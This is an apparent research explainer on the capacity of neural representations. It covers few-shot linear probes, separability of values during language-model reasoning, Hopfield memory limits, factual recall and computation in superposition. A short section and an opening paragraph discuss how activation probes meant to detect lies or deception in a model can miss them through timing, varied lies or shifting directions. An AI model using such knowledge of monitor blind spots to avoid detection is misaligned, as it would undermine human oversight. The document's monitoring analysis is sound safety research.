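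The bias term can cause more errors on new examples of the more varied concept than on those of the other. After one example each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the method correctly classified 87% of new prairie gentians but only 44% of new plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. If lies vary more than honest statements, a probe built this way from a handful of examples will tend to miss lies.

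Li and colleagues point out that dimension has opposite effects in the two theories. A high dimension lowers the number of categories a layer can separate, but helps a probe learn from few examples. In a high-dimensional cloud, the distances from a new point to the training examples are all nearly the same, so it matters less which examples the researcher happened to collect. A layer that separates many known categories well is therefore not always the best one for learning a new category.

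The probe can also work with a random subset of the neurons. Reading n of them divides the signal-to-noise ratio by √(1 + D/n), which is a loss of about 8% when D = 35 and n = 200.

Most of these tests concern visible objects, but *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) found that the theory also accurately predicts how well networks generalise to new abstract rules in visual puzzles. This suggests the theory may also work for other concepts that have no fixed appearance. The geometry behind good performance can differ between systems. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found that accuracy varies across the human visual cortex mainly because of the distance between manifold centres, and across most network layers mainly because of manifold dimension.

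### Separability during a chain of reasoning

Image classifiers process their input in one pass, but a language model that reasons in writing produces new activations with each token (a word or piece of a word). *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) measured how the separability of individual values changes as a model works through a problem.

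The main task was to evaluate nested logical expressions such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)). Each expression forms a tree, and the main dataset had 256 trees with 31 operations each. The model had to solve the operations in a fixed order. For each one, it wrote a header, a "Logic" line with the expression and a "Result" line with the value. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an open-weight model from Mistral, gave the right final answer for 254 of the 256 trees. When told to answer immediately, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

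In the second task, the model read a paragraph of ordinary prose about an applicant. It extracted facts such as age and income, compared four of them with thresholds, combined the results within two groups, and then combined the groups into a final decision. The paragraphs also contained irrelevant facts.

The fixed format let the researchers compare the same moment across all 256 problems. At the end of each header, Logic label and Result label, before the model wrote the value, they sorted the activations by the true value of one operation and computed N*. With two categories, true and false, the capacity is 2/N*. By Cover's count, 256 examples with random labels need about 128 dimensions, which would give a capacity of about 0.016. If all the "true" activations fell on one point and all the "false" ones on another, one dimension would be enough and the capacity would be 2. Capacity here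 measures how easily one value can be read, not how many concepts the layer holds.

In layer 20, the capacity for a value rose as the model wrote the inputs to the operation that produces it, peaked just before the model wrote the value, and then fell quickly to its baseline. It rose again, to a lower peak, when the value became an input to the next operation up the tree. The first rise began in layers 13 to 15 and had spread to all layers by the time the model was about to write the value. After the model wrote it, the value stayed separable for a while in the early layers but not in the middle layers.

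Linear probes trained on the same activations kept a test accuracy above 90% while the model worked on the next two operations, although capacity had dropped almost to the level for random labels. Both results can hold because a probe can use only the few directions that carry the value, and it can make some mistakes. Capacity depends on separating every example after a random projection, so it is high only if the value is prominent in the activations as a whole. Chun and colleagues describe the difference as one between retaining information and having it ready for use.

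Other models and looser formats showed the same pattern:

| Task and format | Model | Final answer right, of 256 | Every step right, of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, fixed format | Ministral 3 8B | 254 | 251 |
| Logic, fixed format | Qwen2.5-14B | 248 | 242 |
| Logic, fixed format | gpt-oss-20b | 200 | 170 |
| Eligibility, fixed format | Ministral 3 8B | 256 | 256 |
| Eligibility, free prose | Ministral 3 8B | 213 | 197 |
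| Eligibility, free prose | Qwen2.5-7B | 166 | 111 |

The second peak might only mean that the model is about to write the earlier value again, since the Logic line normally repeats it. To test this, the researchers had Ministral name the earlier operations without stating their values, and the second peak did not change significantly. In a stricter test, the model replaced the whole logical expression with fifteen asterisks, and the capacity for the earlier values still rose. This capacity also rose in the eligibility task when asterisks replaced the logic of the group decisions, and Ministral still got all 256 cases right.

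These experiments rule out simple repetition as the cause of the second peak. They do not show that the model reasons without text, because it could still look up each earlier value on that value's Result line. In the standard logic task, the more the model attended to an earlier operation it needed, the higher the capacity for that operation's value (a correlation of 0.72). Under the strictest masking, capacity was also lower where the model made more mistakes. Both findings fit the idea that the model makes a value separable in order to use it, but they are correlations. A direct test would reduce a value's separability at the right moment and check whether the answers get worse.

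Chun and colleagues suggest that values fade in the model to save space, based on the finding that the activations at any one moment vary in only about 10 dimensions. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. All 256 problems follow the same template and differ in little besides their logical values, so we would expect a low dimension anyway. A layer with thousands of dimensions also has room for 31 true-or-false values at once.

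### When a monitor should read a concept

If safety-relevant concepts behave like these values, the best time to read one is just before the model acts on it. A monitor that reads only the last token of a long answer could miss the peak, and one that averages over all tokens would dilute it. Since the timing of the peak is usually unpredictable, a monitor would have to read every token and respond to the highest readings. This creates more chances for a false alarm, so the threshold would have to be set on whole transcripts instead of single tokens.

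Timing remains a problem even for the probes that stayed above 90%. The researchers could train them for a known value at a known point in the text, while a deployed monitor usually applies one fixed probe everywhere. A single probe could work just before the model wrote a result, because the direction separating true from false was nearly the same there for every operation. But the direction for a value when the model computed it was mostly at right angles to the direction for the same value when the model used it later. A probe trained only on the point where the model computed a value would probably detect little of it once the model was using it.

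The study tested models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters on tasks made up of known steps, each with a right answer. Chun and colleagues say that larger models and open-ended problems, such as competition mathematics, remain to be tested. Deception may also follow a different time course. The truth value of a logical expression matters at two identifiable moments, whereas an intention to mislead could affect every sentence of an answer, or could shape an early plan and have no further effect while the model carries it out.

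## The Hopfield network: what happens when a memory is overloaded

Each neuron in a Hopfield network receives the output of every other neuron as input, whereas a probe reads activations from outside the network. The feedback between neurons lets the network repair a damaged pattern, but it also makes the network fail suddenly when it stores too many patterns. Capacity here is the largest number P of patterns, each a list of N bits, that a network of N neurons can recall. The load α is again P/N.

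### Storing and recalling a pattern

Each neuron i has a state s_i, which is +1 or −1, and a connection J_ij to every other neuron j. The connections are symmetric, so J_ij = J_ji. To update, a neuron adds up the other neurons' states, weighted by the connections, and takes the sign of the total:

h_i = Σ_j J_ij s_j, and the new s_i is the sign of h_i.

Hopfield (1982) showed that a network of this kind can recover a whole memory from any large enough part of it. The connections come from the Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. If ξ_i^μ is bit i of pattern μ, then

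J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ.

Each pattern makes the connection between two neurons more positive if their bits agree and more negative if they differ. The rule only adds up these changes, so it involves no trial and error.

*Deterministic Hopfield Networks*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with four neurons and one stored pattern, (1, −1, −1, 1). Suppose the network starts from (−1, −1, −1, 1), which has one wrong bit. Its overlap m with the stored pattern (their dot product divided by N) is ½. Because the overlap is positive, every neuron's total input has the same sign as the stored bit, and one update restores the pattern. With three wrong bits, the overlap is −½, and the network settles on the pattern with every bit reversed, which is also always stable.

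Hopfield's network also has an energy,

E = −½ Σ_{i≠j} J_ij s_i s_j.

Whenever one neuron flips to match the sign of its total, the energy falls. It can't fall forever, so a network that updates one neuron at a time must stop at a local minimum. Up to a constant, the energy equals −(N/2) Σ_μ m_μ², where m_μ is the overlap with pattern μ. States that closely resemble a stored pattern therefore have low energy.

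### Interference from the other patterns

Now let the network store P random patterns, and set its state to exactly pattern 1. Neuron i's total is then

h_i = ξ_i^1 + Σ_{μ≥2} ξ_i^μ m_μ.

The first term is the signal, which has size 1 and the right sign, and the rest is interference. Two random patterns agree on about half of their bits, so their overlap is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√N. About P of these overlaps add up with random signs, which gives the interference a standard deviation of √(P/N).

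A bit flips to the wrong value if the interference opposes the signal and is larger than 1. The probability of this is H(√(N/P)), where H is the Gaussian tail probability from Gardner's formula. At P/N = 0.138, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.37, so an error requires a fluctuation of 2.7 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.4%. A network with 4,096 neurons would hold about 565 patterns at this load and get about 15 bits wrong in the first round of updates.

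This error rate rises smoothly as the load passes 0.138, reaching 0.5% at a load of 0.15 and 1.3% at 0.2. If the network updated once and stopped, recall would get worse gradually and there would be no threshold.

### How errors feed on each other

The network keeps updating, however, and the first errors make later ones more likely in two ways. The signal shrinks, because it equals the state's overlap with pattern 1, which is now less than 1. The interference also grows, because the wrong bits flipped under the influence of other stored patterns, and the state now resembles those patterns slightly more than before.

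MIT's lecture notes *Associative Memory and the Hopfield Model* calculate the size of the second effect. If the state has a chance overlap η with another pattern, the resulting push flips bits that were close to the threshold and adds Cη to the overlap, where C depends on how many neurons have totals near zero. That increase adds another C²η, and so on, for a total overlap of η/(1 − C). All the interference grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − C).

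The final state has to be consistent with the interference that it produces. Let x be the ratio of signal to interference, divided by √2. The overlap with the recalled pattern is then m = erf(x), which is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies within √2·x of zero. Combining this with the growth factor gives a single equation:

√(2α) = erf(x)/x − (2/√π) e^(−x²).

The right-hand side starts at zero, rises to a maximum of 0.525 at x ≈ 1.51, and then falls. At a low load, two values of x satisfy the equation. The larger is the stable state in which recall works, and the smaller is unstable. As the load rises, the two solutions move closer until they meet at the maximum, where α = 0.138. Above that load, no solution has a positive overlap.

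This is the main result of Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, who derived it with the replica method and gave a longer treatment in 1987. The overlap is the order parameter, and it is still 0.967 at the threshold, so only about 1.6% of the bits are wrong. Just above the threshold, the theory predicts an overlap of zero. The final error rate gives little warning of this:

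| Load P/N | Wrong bits after one update | Wrong bits in the final state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| 0.10 | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| 0.12 | 0.19% | 0.34% |
| 0.138 (threshold) | 0.36% | 1.6% |
| 0.15 | 0.49% | about 50%, no better than chance |

The collapse affects every pattern, including the first ones stored, which the network once recalled almost perfectly. The Hebbian rule gives all patterns equal weight, so each new one adds interference to all the others.

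Amit and colleagues found that the recalled states have the lowest energy only when the load is below 0.051. Between 0.051 and the collapse at 0.138, the lowest-energy states are spin-glass states, which have no appreciable overlap with any single pattern. The network can still recall a pattern if it starts close enough to it, because an energy barrier proportional to N separates the two kinds of state.

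The value 0.138 depends on the assumption that all replicas are equally similar, which Amit and colleagues knew to be wrong at zero temperature. The correction is small. *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem* reports that one refined calculation gave 0.144 and a later, more thorough one gave 0.1382. Feng, Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved without replicas, in *On the Critical Capacity of the Hopfield Model*, that stable states exist in large networks up to a load of 0.113.

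Simulations confirm the jump but not the complete loss of memory. *Bistable Gradient Networks II* reports that the transition becomes sharper as the network grows, as a first-order transition should. Above the threshold, a network that starts from a stored pattern drifts far from it but keeps some overlap with it. Earlier researchers attributed this discrepancy to the same assumption about replicas.

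### Other standards for recall

The number of patterns a Hopfield network can store depends on whether recalled patterns may contain a few wrong bits. Hopfield allowed a few, and his simulations suggested a limit of 0.1 to 0.2 patterns per neuron. Other researchers allowed none, and proved that patterns in a network of N neurons are stable only up to N/(2 ln N) patterns, a fraction of N that approaches zero as N grows. The two limits seemed to conflict before 1985, but Amit and colleagues showed that both were right because they allowed different amounts of error.

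The stricter limit follows from the one-step error rate, which is roughly e^(−N/2P) when the load is low. A pattern has N bits, so the expected number of errors stays below one only if P is less than N/(2 ln N). *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) proved this limit for recalling most patterns exactly. The limit is half as large if every pattern must be recalled exactly, because about N² bits must then be right instead of N.

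These limits apply to Hebbian connections. If a designer can choose any connections, each neuron becomes a perceptron that takes the other neurons as input and must output the right bit for each of P patterns. Gardner's bound for the perceptron then gives a capacity of 2N patterns, of which the Hebbian rule reaches only 7%.

| Standard | Limit on P | At N = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pattern exact, Hebbian connections | N/(4 ln N) | about 120 |
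| Most patterns exact, Hebbian connections | N/(2 ln N) | about 250 |
| A few wrong bits, Hebbian connections | 0.138N | about 565 |
| Every pattern stable, best possible connections | 2N | about 8,190 |

The bound of 2N patterns applies at zero margin, so one wrong bit might be enough to move the network away from a stored pattern. A network that has to correct wrong bits can store fewer patterns.

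### Dense associative memories

Using a higher power of the overlaps in the energy raises the capacity much further. Hopfield's energy sums the squares of the overlaps, while a dense associative memory sums a higher power, m_μ^r. When the state matches one pattern, that pattern pushes each neuron with a strength of order 1. An unrelated pattern pushes with a strength proportional to its overlap raised to the power r − 1, which is about N^(−(r−1)/2). P such pushes with random signs add up to about √(P/N^(r−1)), so P can grow in proportion to N^(r−1) before the interference exceeds the signal. The capacity therefore grows as N in Hopfield's case, r = 2, and as N² when r = 3.

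*On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017) first showed that the number of patterns a network can recall can grow exponentially with N. This happens when the energy adds up exponentials of the overlaps, e^(N·m_μ), because a matching pattern then outweighs an unrelated one by a factor that also grows exponentially with N.

Storing more patterns requires more connections. Sugawara and Hukushima (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of a three-body Hopfield model with finite connectivity*, point out that the network with power r needs on the order of N^r connections, each joining r neurons, and that updates become correspondingly slower. N^(r−1) patterns of N bits contain N^r bits, so the number of bits per connection doesn't grow. The exponential version has to store the patterns themselves, or something of equal size.

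Higher powers also create many more spurious stable states, which can shrink the region from which the network recovers each pattern. Sugawara and Hukushima studied networks with r = 3 whose neurons each take part in only a few connections. In simulations that began at a stored pattern and gradually added noise, the network kept recalling the pattern up to about the noise level the theory predicted. Simulations that began in a random state and gradually removed noise often got stuck in unrelated states. This could happen even when the network stored only one pattern, which was stable and had no others to interfere with it.

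Dense associative memories are closely related to attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. The transformer compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each available token. It takes exponentials of the similarities, scales them to add up to 1, and uses the resulting weights to average the tokens' value vectors. One update of an exponential memory with continuous states has the same form, with the stored patterns as both keys and values.

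The patterns in this comparison are tokens in the current text, and the model keeps a separate key and value for each one. The exponential capacity is therefore the number of keys a query could distinguish. The number of facts the model's weights can hold is a separate limit, which depends on the number of weights.

### When overload creates features

So far the patterns have been random and unrelated, but real data share structure. Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, kept Hopfield's network and the Hebbian rule and changed only the patterns. They began with M hidden features, each a random list of N values of +1 or −1. To make a pattern, they added the features together with random weights and took the sign of each entry:

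ξ_i = sign((1/√M) Σ_a c_a f_ai),

where f_ai is entry i of feature a, and c_a is its weight in that pattern. The features play the part of concepts and the patterns play the part of examples. The network receives only the examples.

The number of examples per neuron (P/N) and the number of hidden features per neuron (M/N) determine what the network does. Negri and colleagues used the replica method to find three phases.

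In the storage phase, at low P/N, the individual examples are stable. This phase extends up to P/N = 0.138 when there are very many features, because the examples are then almost unrelated. With fewer features, the examples resemble one another more, and the limit falls towards zero.

Above the storage limit the network enters a spin-glass phase, in which it recalls neither examples nor features. If M/N is below 0.138, the features themselves become stable once the number of examples passes a second critical value. Negri and colleagues call this the learning transition. The overlap with a feature jumps from zero to a high value, as abruptly as recall collapses in Hopfield's network. The critical number of examples rises steeply with M/N and becomes infinite at 0.138, so above that ratio more examples never help.

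This happens because the Hebbian rule adds up contributions from all the examples. An example may contain a feature with a positive or a negative weight, but its contribution to the connections that would hold the network in that feature depends on the product of two bits, so the sign of the weight cancels. The contributions of P examples therefore reinforce one another and grow in proportion to P. The parts unique to each example add up with random signs and grow only as √P, so the features stand out once there are enough examples.

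Once P is very large, the peculiarities have averaged away and the connections approach

J_ij ∝ Σ_a f_ai f_aj.

This is the Hebbian rule for storing the M features, although nobody gave them to the network. The features now interfere with one another exactly as Hopfield's random patterns do, so the same limit applies, and they are stable only while M is below 0.138N. In a network of 4,096 neurons, that allows about 565 features, however many examples the network stores.

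Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, studied the same network at still higher loads. They built each example from exactly k features and ran simulations with 32,000 neurons. Well past the learning transition, the stored examples became stable again. Examples the network had never stored, but that were made from the same features, became stable at about the same point.

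| Examples per neuron, with M/N low enough | Stored examples | Hidden features | Unseen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Stable | Not stable | Not stable |
| Above the storage limit | Not stable | Not stable | Not stable |
| Above the learning transition | Not stable | Stable | Not stable |
| Higher still | Stable | Stable | Stable |

At the highest loads, the network no longer stores examples individually. Any network that stores patterns at a low enough load also has stable mixtures of an odd number of them. These mixtures are normally a nuisance because they resemble memories but are not. When the stored patterns are features, however, each example is a mixture of k features, so the network can hold examples it has never received.

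A network can store fewer features if mixtures of them must also be stable. In Hopfield's original network, mixtures of three patterns are stable only below a load of about 0.03. Since features take the place of patterns when P is very large, a network of 4,096 neurons could hold 565 features, but mixtures of three would be stable only if there were fewer than about 120 features. Kalaj and colleagues estimate that the interference in a mixture of k features, relative to the signal, is about √(kM/N). M can therefore grow in proportion to N if k is fixed, but only as √N if every example contains all the features, because k then equals M.

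The theory is approximate. In simulations with 2,000 neurons, Negri and colleagues found a higher storage limit than they had calculated, though the difference shrank in larger networks. Kalaj and colleagues calculated their transitions for a network whose stored examples each contain every feature, but simulated one whose examples each contain only a few. The simulation agreed well with the calculation, and Kalaj and colleagues don't yet know why.

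A network that starts close to a feature will settle on it, but Kalaj and colleagues know of no way to find the features without already knowing something about them. From a random starting point, the network almost always ends in a spin-glass state, so someone could not list its concepts just by letting it run.

### What carries over to language models

The arithmetic of interference carries over most directly. Random directions in N dimensions overlap by about 1/√N, whether they represent stored patterns or concepts, and n such overlaps with random signs add up to about √(n/N). In a Hopfield network every stored pattern contributes to this sum, because the connections contain all of them, but when a probe reads a concept along its own direction, only the other concepts active in that input contribute. With 50 other concepts active at equal strength in a layer of width 4,096, the interference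 has a standard deviation of 0.11, whether the model represents ten thousand concepts or ten million. An M/N above 0.138 therefore does not show that a language model is overloaded.

The sudden collapse is harder to apply to a linear probe, because it comes from repeated updates, and a probe reads the activations once without changing them. The probe's errors should grow smoothly with the number of active concepts, like the Hopfield network's one-step error rate. Hopfield's threshold alone is therefore no reason to expect a probe to fail abruptly. Errors could still build up in the model itself, since it passes activations through many layers and feeds its own output back in as input. But unlike the Hopfield network, it uses different weights at each layer and has no energy function to guarantee that the process settles.

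The value 0.138 is also specific to Hebbian connections and random patterns. Language models learn their weights by gradient descent, which can reduce interference between items that matter. Gardner's bound shows that the best connections hold more than 14 times as many patterns as Hebbian ones. The concepts in a model are not random either, and relations between patterns can help or hurt storage. *Deterministic Hopfield Networks* points out that patterns at right angles to one another don't interfere, while shared features lower the limit for storing individual examples.

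The learning transition may be the most relevant result for interpretability, because it shows how a network could learn to represent concepts that nobody labelled. It also suggests that adding examples can make shared concepts clearer, while adding concepts makes them interfere with each other. Kalaj and colleagues suggest that similar transitions might play a role in transformers, through the connection between exponential memories and attention, but they did not test this on a language model.

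## Facts and computations: limits set by the number of weights

A layer's activations hold what the model is currently processing, and its weights hold what the model has learned. A matrix that connects two layers of width N has N² weights, which limits how many facts it can store and how many new concepts it can compute from the ones it receives. Both limits grow roughly as N²/log N, for nearly the same reason.

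### A memory for facts

The simplest model of factual recall is the linear associative memory. Each fact links an input, such as "France", to an output, such as "Paris", and each input and output has its own random vector of N numbers. The memory is an N × N matrix W. Given an input with vector e, it scores each output vector u by uᵀWe and recalls the output with the highest score. Its capacity is the largest number P of facts, each with its own output, for which some W recalls every fact correctly.

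Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated that in large memories the limit is

P log P / N² = ½,

where log is the natural logarithm. For N = 1,024, this allows about 48,600 facts.

A rough count explains the form of the law. For any fixed W, all P outputs are equally likely to score highest for a given input, so the chance of getting one fact right is 1/P. The chance of getting all P right is about P^(−P), or e^(−P log P). Adjusting the N² weights can make all P facts right if this chance is no smaller than about e^(−N²), so P log P can grow only in proportion to N².

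Finding the constant is harder because all the inputs share the same candidate outputs, so a change that helps one fact can harm many others. Giorlandino and colleagues studied a decoupled model, in which each input has its own independent set of P candidate outputs. The facts then impose independent conditions on W, as random examples do in Gardner's problem, and the same kind of replica calculation gives the threshold of ½. In simulations, the two models failed at indistinguishable loads. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) then proved that the threshold is also ½ in the original model.

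### How the best weights beat the Hebbian rule

The Hebbian rule for this memory sums u eᵀ over all the facts. If the vectors have length about 1, the right output scores about 1, and interference from the other facts gives each wrong output a random score with a standard deviation of about √P/N. The largest of P such scores is about √(2 log P) standard deviations above zero. This largest score reaches 1 when 2P log P = N², which is the threshold above.

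The Hebbian rule can't reach that threshold, because interference disturbs the right scores too. Among P facts, the lowest right score falls about √(2 log P) standard deviations below 1, and its strongest competitor is about as far above zero. The interference has to be half as large to keep the right score above its competitor, which cuts the capacity to P log P / N² = ⅛, or about 13,750 facts at N = 1,024.

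Giorlandino and colleagues found that the best weights leave the wrong scores random and keep nearly all the right scores just above the highest wrong score. Barnfield and colleagues' proof suggests that a small correction to the Hebbian rule is enough to achieve this. They apply the rule to most of the coordinates, which already recalls almost every fact at any load below ½, and reserve a small block of coordinates to correct the few facts that fail. The Hebbian rule's capacity is therefore low mostly because no fact is allowed to fail.

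Giorlandino and colleagues also considered memories with a bottleneck, in which one matrix maps the N inputs to fewer dimensions and a second maps the result back to N dimensions.

| Memory | P log P / N² at capacity | Facts at N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rule | 0.125 | about 13,750 |
| Best weights, bottleneck of N/4 | 0.31 | about 31,400 |
| Best weights, bottleneck of N/2 | 0.46 | about 45,000 |
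| Best weights, no bottleneck | 0.50 | about 48,600 |

A bottleneck of N/4 halves the number of weights but keeps about 65% of the facts. A bottleneck of N/2 leaves the number of weights unchanged but loses 7% of the facts, so the arrangement of the weights matters as well as their number. For the bottlenecks, Giorlandino and colleagues proved that the original model can reach these thresholds, but their proof that nothing can exceed them covers only the decoupled model.

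Real memories of this size hold more facts than the table's estimate. The theory puts the largest of 48,600 random scores at 4.6 standard deviations, but the largest is usually about 4.2, so a correct answer can be retrieved with a lower score. This error shrinks only as 1/log P. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction, N² = P(2 log P − 3 log log P), which raises the estimate at N = 1,024 to about 69,600 facts. Their simulations fit it well, giving a coefficient of −2.97 for the log log P term, compared with the conjectured −3.

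Capacity also rises if the right output only has to score near the top, which may be enough when later layers can refine the answer. Barnfield and colleagues worked out the limit for a memory in which the right score must beat the average of its strongest competitors. If those are the top 1%, their formula gives P = 0.123N², or about 129,000 facts at N = 1,024. This limit no longer includes a logarithm because the right score doesn't have to beat the highest competing score.

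### Bits per weight in language models

Facts of different kinds are easier to compare in bits. Picking one output from P takes log₂ P bits, so a linear memory at the ½ threshold stores 0.72 bits per weight, while a perceptron stores 2. With the conjectured correction, the linear memory's figure at N = 1,024 is about 1.07.

Researchers have measured the same ratio in language models by training them on invented facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes one such test, which uses biographies of fictional people with random attributes. Each biography contains about 47.6 bits, not counting the name, and the score is the number of bits the model has reliably learned divided by its number of parameters. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found about 2 bits per parameter with invented facts, and Morris and colleagues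 (2025) found about 3.6 for GPT-style models. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store about 42 million of these biographies, not counting the names.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) summarises Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models store 2 bits per parameter for facts they have seen 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit for facts they have seen 100 times. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training makes almost no difference, while rounding to 4 bits cuts the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, keep nearly all their capacity. Capacity therefore seems to depend much more on how many parameters a model has than on how many it uses at a time.

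Newer measurements fall in the same range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers on random data and found that they stored about 0.78 bits per parameter, with storage growing almost linearly with size. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. An adapter for the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.00 bits per parameter. Both figures are lower bounds, because longer training or larger datasets might have raised them.

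The linear memory's 0.72 bits doesn't predict these numbers, because it applies to fixed random vectors and a single matrix, whereas a language model also learns its vectors and has nonlinear layers. But both theory and measurement put storage at roughly one to a few bits per weight. The weights therefore hold far more facts than the activations can show at any one time, and a monitor that probes the activations can detect a fact only when the model retrieves it.

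### Counting what a layer can compute

Merely representing concepts takes very few dimensions. Among M random directions in N dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is about √(4 log M / N). Keeping this overlap below 0.1 takes about 5,500 dimensions for a million concepts and only twice as many for a trillion. For a fixed number of active concepts and a fixed error, the number of dimensions needed therefore grows only as log M.

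Computing with concepts takes many more. Adler and Shavit (2024) asked in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* how many logical ANDs, such as "in French and mentions a dog", a layer can compute when its inputs and outputs are both in superposition.

The limit comes from counting the possible settings of the weights. If an architecture can compute any ordered list of M′ ANDs, and only its weights determine which list it computes, then different lists need different weights, because some input gives them different outputs. The weights must therefore have at least as many possible settings as there are lists. M′ distinct ANDs can be ordered in M′! ways, so the weights need at least log₂(M′!) bits, which is roughly M′ log₂ M′. A fixed number of N × N matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of N² bits, so M′ can be at most on the order of N²/log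 N.

The same law applies to facts, because a list of facts also matches P inputs to P outputs in one of P! ways. A million concepts form half a trillion pairs, so choosing one pair takes about 39 bits. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 8 bits per weight holds 134 million bits, so it can specify at most about 3.5 million ANDs in a given order. If training leaves only 2 usable bits in each weight, as the measurements on facts suggest, the limit falls to about 860,000.

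The argument holds for any type of neuron and any pattern of connections, even if the network makes some errors. Adler and Shavit choose lists that differ on so many of the tested inputs that a modest error rate can't make one look like another, as in an error-correcting code. The bound is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. If errors are also allowed, the proven minimum is only a constant number of bits per AND, which would permit on the order of N² ANDs.

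The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list of ANDs. Some lists, such as "all pairs", have very short descriptions. A network built only for one such list needs very few bits to specify which ANDs it computes, so it can compute far more of them.

### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

The obvious way to compute an AND of two concepts is with a dedicated neuron that adds the two inputs, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. Computing the AND of every pair of M concepts this way would take about M²/2 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed how to share neurons among the ANDs in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*.

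Each neuron in the network receives a random subset of the concepts, adds them up and subtracts 1, so it fires only if at least two of its concepts are present. To read "French and dog", one averages all the neurons that receive both concepts. Suppose there are 40,000 neurons and each concept reaches a random 5% of them. About 100 neurons then receive both French and dog, and about 5 of those also receive any given third concept, such as lying.

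| Concepts present | What the 100 neurons do, on average | Reading of "French and dog" |
|---|---|---|
| French, dog | All output 1 | 1 |
| French, dog, lying | 95 output 1 and 5 output 2 | 1.05 |
| French, lying | 5 output 1 and the rest 0 | 0.05 |
| Lying, one other | Almost all output 0 | about 0.003 |

A threshold of ½ gives the right answer every time. The interference stays small as long as few concepts are active at once, however many pairs exist.

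Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of active concepts, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log M. If the concepts reach the layer already in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as √M. Neither result gives practical network sizes, because both describe only growth. Shi and colleagues calculate that the first bound involves log₂⁸ M, which is about 25 billion for a million concepts.

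Adler and Shavit's construction computes a chosen list of ANDs instead of every pair. Each AND gets its own random set of neurons, and the network sends both of its inputs to that set. Only neurons that receive both inputs stay active. The network then averages over the set, removes small errors with a threshold, and compresses the results into N dimensions for the next layer. A concept that takes part in very many ANDs would be sent to too many neurons, so such concepts get random sets of their own, which is closer to Hänni and colleagues' method. The construction needs on the order of √M′ log M′ neurons, which nearly matches the lower bound. The required width grows quickly with the number of active concepts, because k active concepts multiply it by about k·2^k·log M.

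Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, found exact thresholds for a related problem. M concepts have random directions in N dimensions and k of them are active. A separate threshold unit for each pair adds the readings of its two concepts, which should come to 2 if both are present and 1 if only one is. The required width depends on what counts as success and on where the units set their threshold. When k is very small compared with M, it is 16, 8, 4 or 2 times k log M. Their full formulas give these widths for a million concepts with 10 active:

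| Standard | Threshold midway, at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors close to zero | about 2,580 | about 1,520 |
| Every output right, with high probability | about 2,190 | about 1,370 |

A higher threshold helps because only 45 pairs have both concepts present, while about 10 million have just one and could raise a false alarm. The two standards differ because errors come in bursts. Every AND that involves French uses the same reading of French, so one bad reading can corrupt many outputs. Such bursts are rare, but they add a lot to the expected number of errors. Alarms in a monitor that combines many readings would not fail independently either.

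These widths can be small compared with half a trillion pairs because N is only the width of the vector that the units read. Each pair still needs its own unit with its own weights.

### Computing again and again

In a language model, small errors in one layer's outputs become interference in the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore placed an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. With a fixed number of active concepts, their network of width N can carry about N^1.5 concepts through a long series of steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit's construction uses thresholds that remove the errors completely at each stage, and it handles nearly N² concepts. At N = 4,096, these counts are about 260,000 and 17 million.

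Shi and colleagues caution against attributing this gap to exact readout alone. Hänni and colleagues handle long logical circuits on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, while Adler and Shavit handle lists of ANDs with at most two active concepts in the basic version. According to the survey, the proof for long circuits is only a sketch. Nobody has established the best possible rate for repeated computation with many active concepts.

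Both constructions predict that a network computing in superposition must suppress small random disturbances in its activations while preserving real concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They pushed the activations in an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how far they had to push before the activations near the end of the network changed substantially.

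A push along a mixture of two concept directions had to go further than a push along either one alone to have the same effect, so the model was not responding only to the size of the push. The researchers summarised this effect with an exponent p, which is 2 if no direction is special and larger if concept directions are. It was about 2.3 for directions based on contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and about 2 for random directions. The difference matters because a response with p = 2 can single out at most N directions, which is too few for superposition.

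The effect is consistent with error correction but small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either one alone. The experiment also can't show that the models compute new concepts in superposition, only that they treat some directions as such computation would require.

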